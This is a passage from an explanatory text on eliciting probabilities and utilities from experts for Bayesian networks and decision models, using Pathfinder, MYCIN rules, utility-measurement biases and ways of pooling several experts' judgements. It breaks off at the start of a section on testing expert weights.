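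A computer then generates random sets of 16 probabilities and keeps those that agree with everything the expert has said. In one run, Druzdzel and van der Gaag used only four statements, one of which was that needle sharing accounts for 10% to 25% of infections, and collected 10,000 sets. For a person who shared needles and had intercourse without a condom, the probability of infection could still be anything from 0 to 1. The sample is more useful than these limits because it shows how often each value occurs, and its average can go in the table.

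The average depends on the assumption that all the sets that fit are equally likely. Suppose the model has only needle sharing and infection, and the expert says only that infection is more common among people who share needles. The method gives an average probability of infection of two thirds for people who share needles and one third for everyone else. These figures are implausible and come entirely from the assumption. Adding the 0.5% figure for the whole population limits the probability for people who don't share needles to 0.5% or less. The method therefore needs at least a few firm numbers as well as comparisons.

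Random sampling is also slow, because each new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of unknowns, and detailed statements from the expert rule out nearly every random set of probabilities. Druzdzel and van der Gaag deal with this by splitting the network into small groups of variables. If the statements contradict each other, no set fits, and the two researchers then revisit the statements with the expert, starting with the least reliable.

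### Two methods on the same network

Laitila and Virtanen counted how many numbers an expert must supply for several of these methods when the child and each parent have five levels. The table also includes the case of six parents, calculated from their formulas for n parents and m levels.

| Method | Formula | Three parents | Six parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row | mⁿ × (m − 1) | 500 | 62,500 |
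| Noisy-MAX | n × (m − 1)² | 48 | 96 |
| Weighted sum (five typical cases) | m² − m + n | 23 | 26 |
| Ranked nodes | n + 1 | 4 | 7 |

Asking experts for fewer judgements doesn't necessarily produce a better table. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compared weighted sums with ranked nodes at a Brazilian software laboratory, using one network for choosing which features to develop next and another for choosing screen designs. Two people from the projects supplied the judgements for each network, and both methods used the same graph and priors. Eliciting the weighted-sum judgements took 93 minutes for six tables in the first network and 41 minutes for four tables in the second. The researchers did not record comparable times for ranked nodes.

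They then checked 15 imaginary cases to see whether each network gave the outcome that the experts expected. Weighted sums matched the experts in 13 cases, and ranked nodes did so in eight. Perkusich and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with one expert on software costs, in which weighted sums were also more accurate but ranked nodes needed less elicitation.

The two screen designs that the company had chosen ranked highest under both methods, but the probabilities behind the rankings were often very different. For one rejected design, the weighted sums gave a 70% chance of high value, while ranked nodes gave a 95% chance of medium value. A manager could use either method to make a shortlist, but multiplying these probabilities by profits could lead to different decisions depending on the method.

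The two methods were applied differently, which limits the comparison. A facilitator sat with the experts for the weighted sums, while the experts gave their ranked-node answers by spreadsheet and a specialist then chose the combining rule. The 15 cases also test only how faithfully each method reproduced the experts' expectations, not whether those expectations matched real outcomes.

### Pathfinder: similarity networks and partitions

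Noisy-OR, ranked nodes and weighted sums all require the table to follow a formula. For Pathfinder, David Heckerman and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani instead looked for parts of the table that were the same. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) describes the work.

They first tried to draw the network directly but failed because, with so many diseases and features, they were not comfortable judging which features were independent. Heckerman then invented the similarity network, which splits the job into comparisons between diseases that are easily confused. For Hodgkin's disease and mononucleosis, for example, the expert draws a small network containing only the features that help tell them apart, with arrows between features that depend on each other. *Dependence and Relevance* (2016) includes a feature if it is related to the disease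 when only the diseases being compared are possible.

A simple algorithm merges the small networks into one. The comparisons only have to connect all the diseases, directly or through others, so 60 diseases need as few as 59 comparisons out of 1,770 possible pairs. Heckerman designed the method for patients with only one disease, which is a reasonable assumption for lymph nodes. *Similarity Networks for the Construction of Multiple-Faults Belief Networks* extends the method to patients with several diseases at once.

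Once the graph was complete, Heckerman used a second tool, the partition, to fill in the tables. For each feature, the expert sorts the diseases into groups within which the feature has the same distribution, and gives that distribution once per group. For a feature with four possible values, asking about 60 diseases separately takes 180 numbers, while sorting them into five groups reduces this to 15. Heckerman (1991) explains in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that people find it easier to judge that two things are independent than to estimate the probability of either.

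| | Simple-Bayes version | Version with dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features and diseases | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Building the similarity network | none | 35 hours |
| Probabilities in the tables | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Calculated using partitions | none | 61,118 |
| Supplied by the expert | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Time the expert took to supply them | 40 hours | 39 hours |

The simple-Bayes version took about 48 hours to build and the version with dependencies about 85 (the itemised hours add up to 82). The version with dependencies has four and a half times as many probabilities, but Nathwani supplied fewer of them than for the simple-Bayes version, in about the same time. Nearly all the extra work went into deciding what depended on what. He gave about 350 probabilities an hour, roughly one every ten seconds, which is too fast to use probability wheels or lotteries.

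Some of the added dependencies made the questions easier. In the simple version, Nathwani had to say how often each disease produced a certain colour in the material around the nucleus of large cells. That colour depends on the kind of cell, so he had to average over the kinds in his head. In the new version, he gave the probability of each kind and then the probability of each colour for that kind, and the computer did the averaging.

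Splitting one disease into two can also save a builder from adding dependencies. Necrotizing lymphadenitis has two forms. In one, dead tissue is always present and there are sometimes many plasma cells (a type of immune cell). In the other, Kikuchi's, dead tissue may be absent, but there are never many plasma cells. A model that treats the two forms as one disease and the two features as independent would treat a sample with many plasma cells and no dead tissue as possible, although neither form can produce it. Listing the forms separately avoids this error without adding an arrow between the features.

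Edward Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors for MYCIN, doubted that the revival of probability would answer the objections of the 1970s until someone built a large, working system. In the foreword to Heckerman's book, he said that Pathfinder had convinced him. But the hours in the table probably understate the effort required. In his acknowledgements, Heckerman thanks Nathwani for four months of painstaking work on building and evaluating the model, and few experts would give that much time to a program they were not helping to create.

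The shortcuts also made the finished model harder to change. If a disease never occurs without dead tissue, the expert can skip every question about what else a pathologist would see in a sample with the disease but no dead tissue. If the expert later raises the probability of that combination from 0 to 0.01, the skipped answers are needed. Heckerman's software left the user to notice this. He and Nathwani checked carefully, but still made several mistakes of this kind while revising the probabilities.

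## Eliciting utilities and costs

Pathfinder also needed a utility for every pairing of a disease with a diagnosis, and each utility depended only partly on medical knowledge. Nathwani knew what happens to patients when Hodgkin's disease goes untreated, but how bad that is compared with unnecessary chemotherapy depends on what the patient cares about.

### What makes a cost hard to ask for

Many probabilities can eventually be checked against what happens. If a pathologist gives each of a hundred patients a 0.1 chance of Hodgkin's disease and 30 turn out to have it, the probabilities were too low, and a scoring rule can penalise them. No later event can show that a utility of 0.40 was too low, so an elicitor can check only whether a person's answers agree with one another. Observing people's choices only partly helps, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A patient who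 turns down chemotherapy may dread the treatment or doubt the diagnosis.

Utilities should also reflect the preferences of whoever lives with the outcome, who is often not the expert. Heckerman and Nathwani report that Nathwani's initial preferences differed from a typical patient's. Experts have concerns that the patient being diagnosed has little reason to share. They like to distinguish diseases with the same treatment and prognosis, because this helps research and so benefits future patients. A wrong diagnosis also embarrasses them and may bring a lawsuit.

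Some costs are easier to elicit, such as the price of a part or the hours a repair takes, which a mechanic can estimate from experience. Pain, disability and the risk of death have no market price, and most of the methods in this section are meant for valuing them.

### The questions

Three of the standard questions ask people to trade a health problem (here, 20 years of back pain) against something they can count.

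| Method | Sample question | Answer | Utility of back pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | An operation would give you 20 years in full health if it works and kill you at once if it fails. What chance of success would leave you unable to decide between the operation and the pain? | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Certainty equivalent | An operation has a 70% chance of giving you 20 years in full health and a 30% chance of killing you. How many years with back pain, for certain, would be just as good? | 20 years | 0.70 × 20/20 = 0.70 |
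| Time trade-off | How many years in full health would be just as good as 20 years with back pain? | 13 years | 13/20 = 0.65 |

If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the operation in the standard gamble has an expected utility of 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70. Someone who can't choose between the operation and the pain must value the pain at 0.70. The certainty equivalent fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome instead. The time trade-off involves no risk, but it assumes that every year of life counts equally. If a year with back pain is worth u, 20 such years are worth 20u, and setting 20u equal to 13 gives u = 0.65. Health economists multiply these values by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments.

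Small harms are easier to value in money than in risk of death. Few people could say whether they would accept a 3-in-a-million or a 30-in-a-million risk of death to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, but most could name a sum of money. The difficulty is putting money and death on the same scale, which early methods did by simple proportion. Heckerman and Nathwani give the example of someone who would want $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. By proportion, that person should agree to certain death for $10 million.

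In 1980 the decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a model that avoids this absurdity. For risks of death below about 1 in 1,000, the sum a person wants for accepting the risk is proportional to it. For larger risks the sum rises faster, and beyond some probability of death no sum is enough. In the proportional range, a person therefore has a fixed price for a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which an analyst can use to convert dollars into risk. The conversion depends on what the person can afford. If two people would each pay $100 to avoid a nuisance, it is as bad as 5 micromorts for the one who would pay $20 to avoid a micromort, and as bad as 50 for the one who would pay only $2.

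Many outcomes have several attributes that matter. The patient considering bypass surgery cares about length of life, pain and cost, and Henrion and colleagues point to multiattribute utility theory as a way to combine these into one number. In the simplest version, each option gets a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute, and the total is a weighted average. To find the weights, the elicitor asks the patient to imagine the worst level of every attribute, say five years of life, severe chest pain and a bill of $40,000, and to choose which one to change to its best level first. Suppose the patient chooses fifteen years over five and gives that change 100 points, then gives 60 points to removing the pain and 40 to removing the bill. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for length of life, 0.3 for pain and 0.2 for cost.

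| | Length of life (0.5) | Chest pain (0.3) | Cost (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 12 years: 0.7 | Mild: 0.8 | $40,000: 0 | 0.59 |
| Drugs | 9 years: 0.4 | Moderate: 0.4 | $10,000: 0.75 | 0.47 |

The elicitor asks about changes between stated levels because a weight has no meaning without them. If the most expensive option cost $4,000, eliminating the bill should earn about 4 points instead of 40. In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people who simply rate how important cost is tend to give it much the same weight whatever the range. Adding the scores assumes that the attributes don't interact. In this example, eliminating the pain is worth 0.3 whether the patient has five years left or fifteen. Quality-adjusted life years multiply quality by length instead, so the same relief is worth three times as much over fifteen years as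 over five.

### How far the answers disagree

According to expected utility theory, a person's utility for back pain should be the same whichever question the elicitor asks. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested this in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* by asking people for a certainty equivalent and later for the matching probability, or in the reverse order. The probability-based answers implied systematically higher utilities.

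Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, asked 65 economics students five versions of the question in sessions at least a week apart. One health state involved some trouble with walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. Every gamble in the table ends in immediate death if it fails. The last column shows the result of applying expected utility to the median answers, counting each year equally.

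| Question | Median answer | Implied utility |
|---|---|---|
| What chance of 13 healthy years is as good as 13 years in this state for certain? | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| How many years in this state, for certain, are as good as that gamble? | 17 years | 0.58 × 13/17 = 0.44 |
| How many healthy years must the gamble offer, at the same chance, to be as good as 13 certain years in this state? | 17 years | 0.58 × 17/13 = 0.76 |
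| What chance of 13 healthy years is as good as a 0.35 chance of 13 years in this state? | 0.16 | 0.16/0.35 = 0.46 |
| How many healthy years, at a 0.35 chance, are as good as 13 years in this state at a 0.35 chance? | 6 years | 6/13 = 0.46 |

The second and third questions used each student's own answer to the first, so a consistent student would have said 13 years both times. The state is worth 0.76 or 0.44 depending on the wording, which could easily reverse a decision about surgery.

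The last two questions, in which both options are risky, gave results that did not differ significantly from each other, while most of the other differences were significant. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that asking people to compare a sure outcome with a gamble produces utilities that are too high if the analyst assumes expected utility. Andreoni and Sprenger's *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2010) found something similar in experiments, where expected utility described choices well except near certainty, when it failed for about 40% of people. An elicitor can therefore reduce the problem by offering two gambles, but this makes a hard question harder because the patient has to compare two chances of dying.

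Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities …*, works out the direction in which each elicitation question should bias the answer. People tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are. If someone answers 0.70 in a standard gamble but treats a 0.70 chance as if it were 0.55, the true utility is 0.55. People also mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. They take the sure outcome as their starting point, so they see death in the gamble as a loss and demand a higher chance of success before accepting the gamble. Both effects push the standard gamble answer above the true utility.

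The time trade-off can err in either direction. Giving up years feels like a loss, so people give up too few, which raises the measured utility. People also usually value the next few years more than distant ones, which lowers it. For example, if the value of a lifespan grew with its square root, someone who judged 13 healthy years to be as good as 20 years with back pain would have a utility of √0.65, or about 0.81, for back pain, but the usual formula would give 0.65. Changing the question can reverse the first error. If the elicitor asks how many years with back pain are as good as 13 healthy years, the loss is in health instead of time, and reluctance to accept it lowers the measured utility.

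Some analysts defend the standard gamble because it is based on expected utility, which they think decisions should follow. Bleichrodt agrees that decisions should follow expected utility but objects to assuming it when measuring utilities, because people's answers may not fit the theory. When they don't, a formula that assumes they do produces wrong inputs for an otherwise sound decision.

The alternative is to correct the answers. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured how each of 97 students weighted probabilities, losses and distant years, and adjusted that student's utilities accordingly. Before correction, the average utility of a mild health problem was 0.75 with the standard gamble and 0.67 with the time trade-off, and that of a state with severe pain was 0.52 and 0.39. After correction, the averages were 0.51 and 0.49 for the mild problem and 0.32 and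 0.28 for the severe one, and the remaining differences between the methods were not significant.

It is less clear that the corrected numbers are right. The corrected value for slight trouble with walking and daily activities is about 0.5, where full health is 1, but the official Dutch value is 0.876. Lipman and colleagues call for more work on this, and note that the gap between the methods remained when they used standard formulas for the adjustments instead of each student's measured curves. The adjustments also come from prospect theory, a description of how people choose under risk, and Andreoni and Sprenger strongly reject its account of how people weight probabilities.

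People's preferences also depend on how outcomes are described, even when the numbers are identical. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues told people about two treatments for lung cancer. Some read that 90 out of 100 patients survive surgery, while all survive radiation therapy, and that more surgery patients are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 in 100 dying during surgery or soon after and none during radiation. The share who preferred radiation was 18% in the first group and 44% in the second. Doctors were as susceptible as patients, so asking doctors to answer for patients would not have avoided the effect. An elicitor can describe each outcome both ways and ask the person to resolve any difference, but there is no agreed way to decide which answer reflects their true preference.

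### Pathfinder's utility model

Nathwani provided the utilities for Pathfinder because he knew the consequences of each correct or mistaken diagnosis. He imagined having each disease himself to set his professional concerns aside.

The interviewers first estimated his price for a small risk by asking how much he would pay to avoid chances of death ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. His answers, each divided by the risk, agreed to within a factor of two, and their median was $20 million in 1988 dollars, or $20 per micromort. In Howard's model, payments are proportional to risk only up to 1 in 1,000. All the risks he was asked about are at or above that limit, so the price for tiny risks is an extrapolation from larger ones.

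For minor outcomes, the interviewers asked what he would pay to avoid them. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of two weeks on antibiotics. An answer of $100, divided by $20 per micromort, is 5 micromorts, and the utility is

1 − 5 × 0.000001 = 0.999995

Money would not work for grave outcomes, because the proportional rule no longer holds for them. Nathwani instead imagined, for example, that he had Hodgkin's disease and a pathologist had diagnosed mononucleosis. A magic pill would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him, immediately and painlessly, with probability p. He gave the p at which he was indifferent between taking the pill and not taking it, and the utility is 1 − p. This is a standard gamble, with the flaws already described. If he had said 0.6, the utility would be 0.40, as for the missed cancer in the first worked case.

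Both answers are now on one scale. The missed cancer costs 0.6 and the antibiotics cost 0.000005, which is 120,000 times less. Someone rating outcomes from 0 to 100 would have given the antibiotics 100, which treats their cost as zero. That small cost matters when a disease is very unlikely and its treatment is mild.

To avoid giving about 3,600 separate utilities, Nathwani first grouped diseases with the same treatment and outlook. This left 36 groups and 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs. He and Heckerman then split many of the remaining utilities into three parts: how bad the disease is when treated correctly, how much worse it becomes if the right treatment is delayed, and how bad a treatment is for someone who doesn't need it. If every utility could be split this way, three numbers per group, or 108 in all, would be enough. In practice, the split removed more than 80% of the 1,296 questions, leaving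 fewer than 260.

The utility model still took about 60 hours to build, roughly 50% more than the 39 hours Nathwani spent on probabilities for the later version of the program. Each remaining question took around 15 minutes on average, compared with ten seconds for a probability. Nathwani could give probabilities from years of looking at lymph nodes, but he had to work out from scratch what he would risk to be rid of each disease.

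The resulting utilities were the preferences of one healthy pathologist imagining himself ill. The team barred the program from recommending a diagnosis because another patient's utilities could change the advice. Interviewing every patient would have solved the problem but would have been extremely slow and expensive. The team hoped that pathologists would start reporting probabilities instead of a single disease, and that doctors and patients would eventually choose treatments together using a shared decision model.

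Pathfinder recommended which feature to look at next, and this advice also depended on the utilities. It chose features the way Gorry and Barnett's program chose tests, by weighing the expected gain against the cost, with dollars converted to micromorts. To test how much the utilities mattered, the team built a second version with very crude ones. These assigned a cost of 0 to mistaking one benign disease for another or one cancer for another, and the maximum cost of 1 to confusing a benign disease with a cancer. The two versions often suggested similar features, though the study was informal and Heckerman and colleagues report no figures. One likely reason for the agreement is that many features cost almost nothing to check under a microscope, so any sensible utilities will favour looking at the ones that separate the leading diseases.

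### The treatment threshold

A decision about whether to treat one disease needs far less than Pathfinder's table. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it, which is the utility of having the disease with treatment minus the utility of having it without. Let H be the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it, which is the utility of being healthy and left alone minus the utility of being healthy and treated. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile if

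p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this threshold in 1975. The first patient in the worked case had an H of 0.03 and a B of 0.45.

Rearranging the inequality gives p / (1 − p) > H / B, so only the ratio of H to B matters. The elicitor doesn't need to place either of them on a scale from death to full health, and can instead ask, "How many people would you treat needlessly so that one person who has the disease gets treated?" The first patient's utilities imply an answer of 15, since 0.45 is 15 times 0.03, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 15), or about 0.06 as before. The utilities of the patient who dreaded chemotherapy imply an answer of only 4.5.

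The formula also explains why doctors sometimes treat very unlikely diseases. Heckerman and colleagues suggest that a patient with a 0.001 chance of syphilis may reasonably want antibiotics. If the antibiotics have a disutility of 5 micromorts, the benefit of treating syphilis must exceed 999 × 5, or about 5,000 micromorts, so treatment is worthwhile for anyone who would accept a 0.5% risk of immediate death to avoid the effects of untreated syphilis.

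The ratio is enough to decide whether to treat, but not whether a test is worth its cost. Suppose H and B are 0.0003 and 0.0045 instead of 0.03 and 0.45. The threshold is the same. For a patient at the threshold, a perfect test would save 15/16 of H on average, because it would spare healthy patients the treatment. That saving is 0.028 with the larger values and 0.00028 with the smaller ones, so a test that costs 0.001 is worth using only with the larger values. Choices among several treatments also need more than one ratio.

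### Decision curves and cost curves

A model's builders often don't know the ratio, or know that it varies among patients. Decision curves, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, show how useful a model is at every threshold a patient might have. If the threshold is t, the odds t/(1 − t) equal H/B, so each needless treatment cancels that fraction of a needed one. The net benefit of using the model on n patients is

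net benefit = (needed treatments)/n − (needless treatments)/n × t/(1 − t)

A hypothetical model estimates the probability of cancer for each of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have it. At each threshold, doctors treat everyone whose estimated probability is above it.

| Threshold | Treated with cancer | Treated without cancer | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
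| 2% | 87 | 350 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 84 | 250 | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 78 | 150 | 0.061 | 0.000 |

At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.078 − 0.150 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.061, which is equivalent to treating 61 cancer patients per 1,000 with no needless treatment. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A clinic whose patients all have thresholds between 5% and 10% should use the model, and nobody has to agree on an exact figure. At 2%, it would do better to treat everyone, because the model's probabilities are faulty and 13 of the 563 patients it puts below 2%, or 2.3%, have cancer. Vickers and Elkin's method therefore replaces a question about one ratio with an easier question about a plausible range, but the answer still depends on preferences.

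Cost curves do the same job for a rule with a fixed cutoff. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed them around 2000 to compare classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They also allow for not knowing how common the disease will be where doctors use the program. If a share p of patients have the disease, the horizontal axis shows

x = p × B / (p × B + (1 − p) × H)

which runs from 0, where only needless treatments matter, to 1, where only missed cases do. The vertical axis shows the average cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every patient wrong:

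cost = (share of cases missed) × x + (share of healthy people treated) × (1 − x)

Each cutoff is then a straight line. In the invented model, the 10% cutoff misses 22% of cancers and treats 17% of healthy people, so its line rises from 0.17 on the left to 0.22 on the right. The 2% cutoff misses 13% and treats 39%, so its line falls from 0.39 to 0.13. The lines cross at about x = 0.71. If a tenth of patients have cancer, the 2% cutoff is better when a missed cancer is more than 22 times as bad as a needless treatment. If a fifth have it, the threshold is about 10 times. A hospital can read the graph using its own estimates of how common cancer is and how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless treatment. If all plausible values of x fall on the same side of the crossing, it doesn't need a precise estimate of either.

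### Preferences hidden in rules

Builders of rule-based systems rarely asked anyone for utilities, but their rules contained preferences. One MYCIN rule was that doctors should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

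Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the steps missing from the rule against giving children tetracycline. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth, which permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. The expert left these steps out of the rule because they are the same for every child. Clancey noticed the gap while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules, because MYCIN could repeat a rule but could not justify it. He suggested grouping the reasons for avoiding drugs under headings such as "undesirable body changes", which also covers nausea and diarrhoea. These headings would help a student remember the rule, but they would not show how undesirable each change is.

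A doctor needs to know how undesirable discoloured teeth are when the infection is dangerous and other drugs are likely to fail. Suppose a child's parents consider discoloured teeth as bad as a risk of 200 micromorts. If tetracycline lowers the child's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 compared with the next best drug, it saves 100 micromorts, and the rule against tetracycline gives the right advice. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 100, it saves 10,000 micromorts, and the rule is badly wrong. The rule gives the same advice in both cases because it includes neither the parents' preference nor the reduction in risk. A doctor who sees only the rule can't tell whether its author considered the second case.

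Preferences were harder to see in certainty factors. Clancey found that the factors in MYCIN's rules about causes of disease generally combined how strongly the evidence pointed to an organism with how important it was to consider that organism when choosing drugs. A factor of 0.4 could come from fairly good evidence of a harmless organism or weak evidence of a deadly one. If a new drug made the deadly organism easy to treat, someone would have to lower the factor even though the evidence had not changed, and nothing in the rule base would show which factors to update. In a model that separates probabilities from utilities, only the utility would need to change.

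Reminder systems, which prompt doctors about things like overdue tests, raise the same problem. Anyone who writes a rule that triggers a reminder whenever certain conditions hold is deciding how many false alarms one useful reminder is worth, usually without writing it down. In *Representing CARE rules in a decision theoretic formalism*, Wagner, Overhage and colleagues rewrote the rules of one such system as a decision model with explicit probabilities of true and false alarms and a utility for each. They also removed the assumption that each reminder is independent of the others. They hypothesized that a system built this way would perform better than a rule-based one, and the new model was a step towards testing that.

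## Combining the judgements of several experts

Nathwani gave Pathfinder's probabilities and utilities on his own, but he settled the meaning of its terms with three other lymph-node specialists, Costan Berard, Jerome Burke and Ronald Dorfman. The four had been using phrases such as "mild capsule thickening" and "prominent necrosis" in different senses, and they disagreed about how many cells counted as "rare". Each pathologist argued for one reading, and in most cases all four then accepted the same one. When they couldn't agree, Nathwani decided, as the system's main author. Heckerman and colleagues compare this process to co-authors settling a disagreement over a manuscript.

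Experts need to agree on definitions before they estimate probabilities, because averaging their estimates can't correct for a difference in meaning. Suppose that 30% of patients with some disease have one to five cells of a certain type in a sample, and another 20% have six to ten. A pathologist who takes "rare" to mean one to five cells will say that the cells are rare in 30% of patients, and one who takes it to mean one to ten will say 50%. Both are right by their own definitions, but the average of 40% is wrong under either.

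Experts who agree on the terms may still give different probabilities. An elicitor can ask them to discuss the question until they reach a joint answer, or collect separate answers and combine them with a formula.

### Reaching a number by discussion

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, without meeting. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts revise their own. After a few rounds the organiser takes the median or average. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a stated amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but a narrower spread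 doesn't prove that the answer is better, since some people move towards the middle only because others are there.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a set of instructions, templates and software that the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. Experts using it usually meet as a group. Each expert first makes private judgements, for example by giving quartiles or by placing counters on a grid to form a histogram. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group, and the experts explain why their judgements differ. The group then gives a single set of judgements, which the facilitator turns into the final distribution.

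These last judgements are meant to be those of a "rational impartial observer", an imaginary person who has heard the whole discussion and has no stake in it, so the experts don't have to give up their own opinions. Suppose three specialists put a complication rate at 10% and a fourth says 30%. The simple average is 15%. An impartial observer might settle near 25% if only the fourth had seen recent cases, or near 10% if the fourth had misread the question.

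Discussion also has risks. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists dominating personalities, stubborn ones and the halo effect, in which a person's reputation makes everything they say more persuasive. A skilled facilitator can limit these effects, but the group's final curve comes with no evidence that the group estimates well.

### Averaging the answers

The simplest formula is the linear average (or linear pool). Each expert's probability gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the combined probability is

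P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The logarithmic average multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of adding them. For each possible state, it raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products to sum to 1 across the states. With equal weights, this is the rescaled geometric mean.

The two can give very different answers. Suppose that two pathologists judge the same tissue sample, and one thinks Hodgkin's disease is a real possibility while the other has all but ruled it out:

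| | Hodgkin's disease | Mononucleosis |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist A | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Pathologist B | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Linear average | 0.1005 | 0.8995 |
| Geometric means, before rescaling | 0.0141 | 0.8940 |
| Logarithmic average | 0.016 | 0.984 |

The first patient in the worked case wanted treatment if the probability of cancer exceeded about 0.06, so the linear average leads to chemotherapy and the logarithmic average does not. Using the linear average amounts to being unsure which pathologist to believe and giving each an even chance. The logarithmic average gives much more influence to an expert who is nearly certain. If B had said 0, the logarithmic average would be 0 whatever A said.

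The logarithmic average has the advantage of giving the same result whether the experts' probabilities are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the pathologists now see a feature with a likelihood ratio of 11. Averaging linearly and then updating gives 0.55, but updating each pathologist's probability and then averaging linearly gives 0.37. The logarithmic average gives 0.15 in either order. It also preserves independence that the experts agree on. Suppose one expert gives each of two findings a probability of 0.9, another gives each 0.1, and both consider the findings independent. The linear average gives each finding a probability of 0.5 but gives both together 0.41 instead of 0.25, so the combined model contains a dependence that neither expert believes in. Builders of a Bayesian network can avoid this by averaging each probability table separately instead of the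 experts' complete models.

For quantities such as sales or tumour length, many people average the experts' quantiles, which can produce a range that every expert thinks very unlikely. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that this method produced ranges that failed a standard statistical test in 18 of 33 studies. Averaging the full distributions instead leaves substantial probability on each expert's range.

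Even someone who wants only a single best estimate should avoid averaging the experts' medians. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

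### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights are the obvious choice when nobody knows which experts are better. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts to find out. His method, which he calls the classical model, has five steps.

1. The analyst adds seed questions to the questions that matter. These come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study of salmonella, for example, the seeds could come from confidential reports of outbreaks in Dutch provinces. For every question, the experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
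2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall in each of the four intervals that these percentiles create. A well-calibrated expert should have about 5% of them below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfect calibration would miss these proportions by at least as much.
3. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. For a percentage, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score.
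4. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get a weight of zero. Everyone else's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information.
5. The analyst uses these weights in a linear average of the experts' distributions for the questions that matter.

The calibration score in the second step depends on the statistic

2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where M is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. A standard chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom converts it into a probability. This invented panel answered ten seed questions:

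| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0 |

Expert C gives narrow ranges that usually miss the truth, so C's calibration score falls below a cut-off of 0.05. Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of 530 experts would also fall below it. The calibration score varies over several orders of magnitude and the information score doesn't, so an expert can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges that miss the truth.

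Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into small differences in calibration, although the experts' weights depend on them. In their example, two experts answered ten questions identically, except that one expert's median was exactly right on four of them. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true answer that equals the median counts as lying in the interval below it.

The theory requires a cut-off but does not specify its value. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits the statistician Simon French with the usual solution. The analyst scores the weighted average from each cut-off on the seed questions, as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that scores best. This often leaves few experts with any weight. In one study of ice sheets, the best combination used only two. The others still help set the range of possible values, and some analysts choose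 a low cut-off so that every expert has some weight.

### Tests of the weights

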